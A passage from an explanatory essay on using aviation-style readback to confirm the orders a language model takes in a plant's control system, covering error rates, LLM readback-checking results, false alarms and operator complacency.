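If a mistake takes two hours to fix and a check takes 30 seconds, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 0.4%. If the mistake takes only five minutes to fix, the chance has to be above 10%. A plant therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of action, and each threshold works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated for that kind of action.

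### Readback and its cost

Aviation relies on a different safeguard called readback, in which the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller checks it. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* quotes the US rule that makes controllers responsible for ensuring that readbacks are correct. International guidance in *Read-back or Hear-back* says that "Roger" should never replace the readback of a clearance, since it doesn't show what the pilot heard.

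People still miss many readback errors. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) reports that 1% to 4% of readbacks contain an error and that 40% to 60% of those errors go undetected, which leaves between 4 and 24 undetected errors per 1,000 readbacks. NASA ASRS's *Readback / Hearback* illustrates the danger with a night descent in which the crew saw a mountain only seconds before the cockpit's pull-up alarm sounded.

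Language models could help by checking readbacks. Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial readbacks, 700 of which contained errors. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same consequence-aware score for reading instructions, but GPT-4o-mini underestimated the danger of 459 faulty readbacks, and Qwen-Plus underestimated only 49. When judging whether a readback was correct, GPT-4o-mini was right 79% of the time and Qwen-Plus 78%, not far above the 70% they would have scored by rejecting every readback. Fine-tuned small models reached 93% to 95%.

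Real errors are much rarer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 readbacks are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It will raise 16 real alarms and 98 false ones. Controllers may start to ignore the alarms if six in seven are false.

When a model takes orders, the readback should describe what the software is about to do. If the model misreads "AHU-01 SAT 13" as a room temperature setting, "Cool the rooms to 13°C" would expose the mistake, which repeating the operator's words would hide. The readback should also show important conditions the order left out, such as "no stopping point", because they are otherwise easy to overlook. Readback can't catch an order that was wrong from the start, because it will match what the operator typed even if they meant 18°C and typed 13.

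Checking a readback takes little time for one order, but the time adds up, and lapses in attention may be a bigger problem. An operator who has approved 200 correct readbacks is likely to approve the next one without reading it. Fluent wording may make this worse. Ghazanfari and colleagues warn that listeners use fluency to decide how closely to check. Trained controllers miss about half of readback errors, so a plant shouldn't assume that its operators will catch nearly all of a model's errors.

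Aviation limits the burden of confirmation by focusing readbacks on the most important information. Under the US guidance reproduced in *2-4-3. PILOT ACKNOWLEDGMENT/READ BACK*, pilots should read back "the numbers", but they can acknowledge many other messages with "Roger" or "Wilco". A plant could similarly require confirmation only for orders that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

Software can screen orders first, either by checking them against rules, as in verifier-guided revision, or by comparing different models' readings, as was done for building names. Both methods can miss a plausible misreading, so a person still needs to check the most dangerous orders. An organisation can test how well its operators catch misreadings by inserting wrong readbacks into simulator sessions and counting how many they approve.
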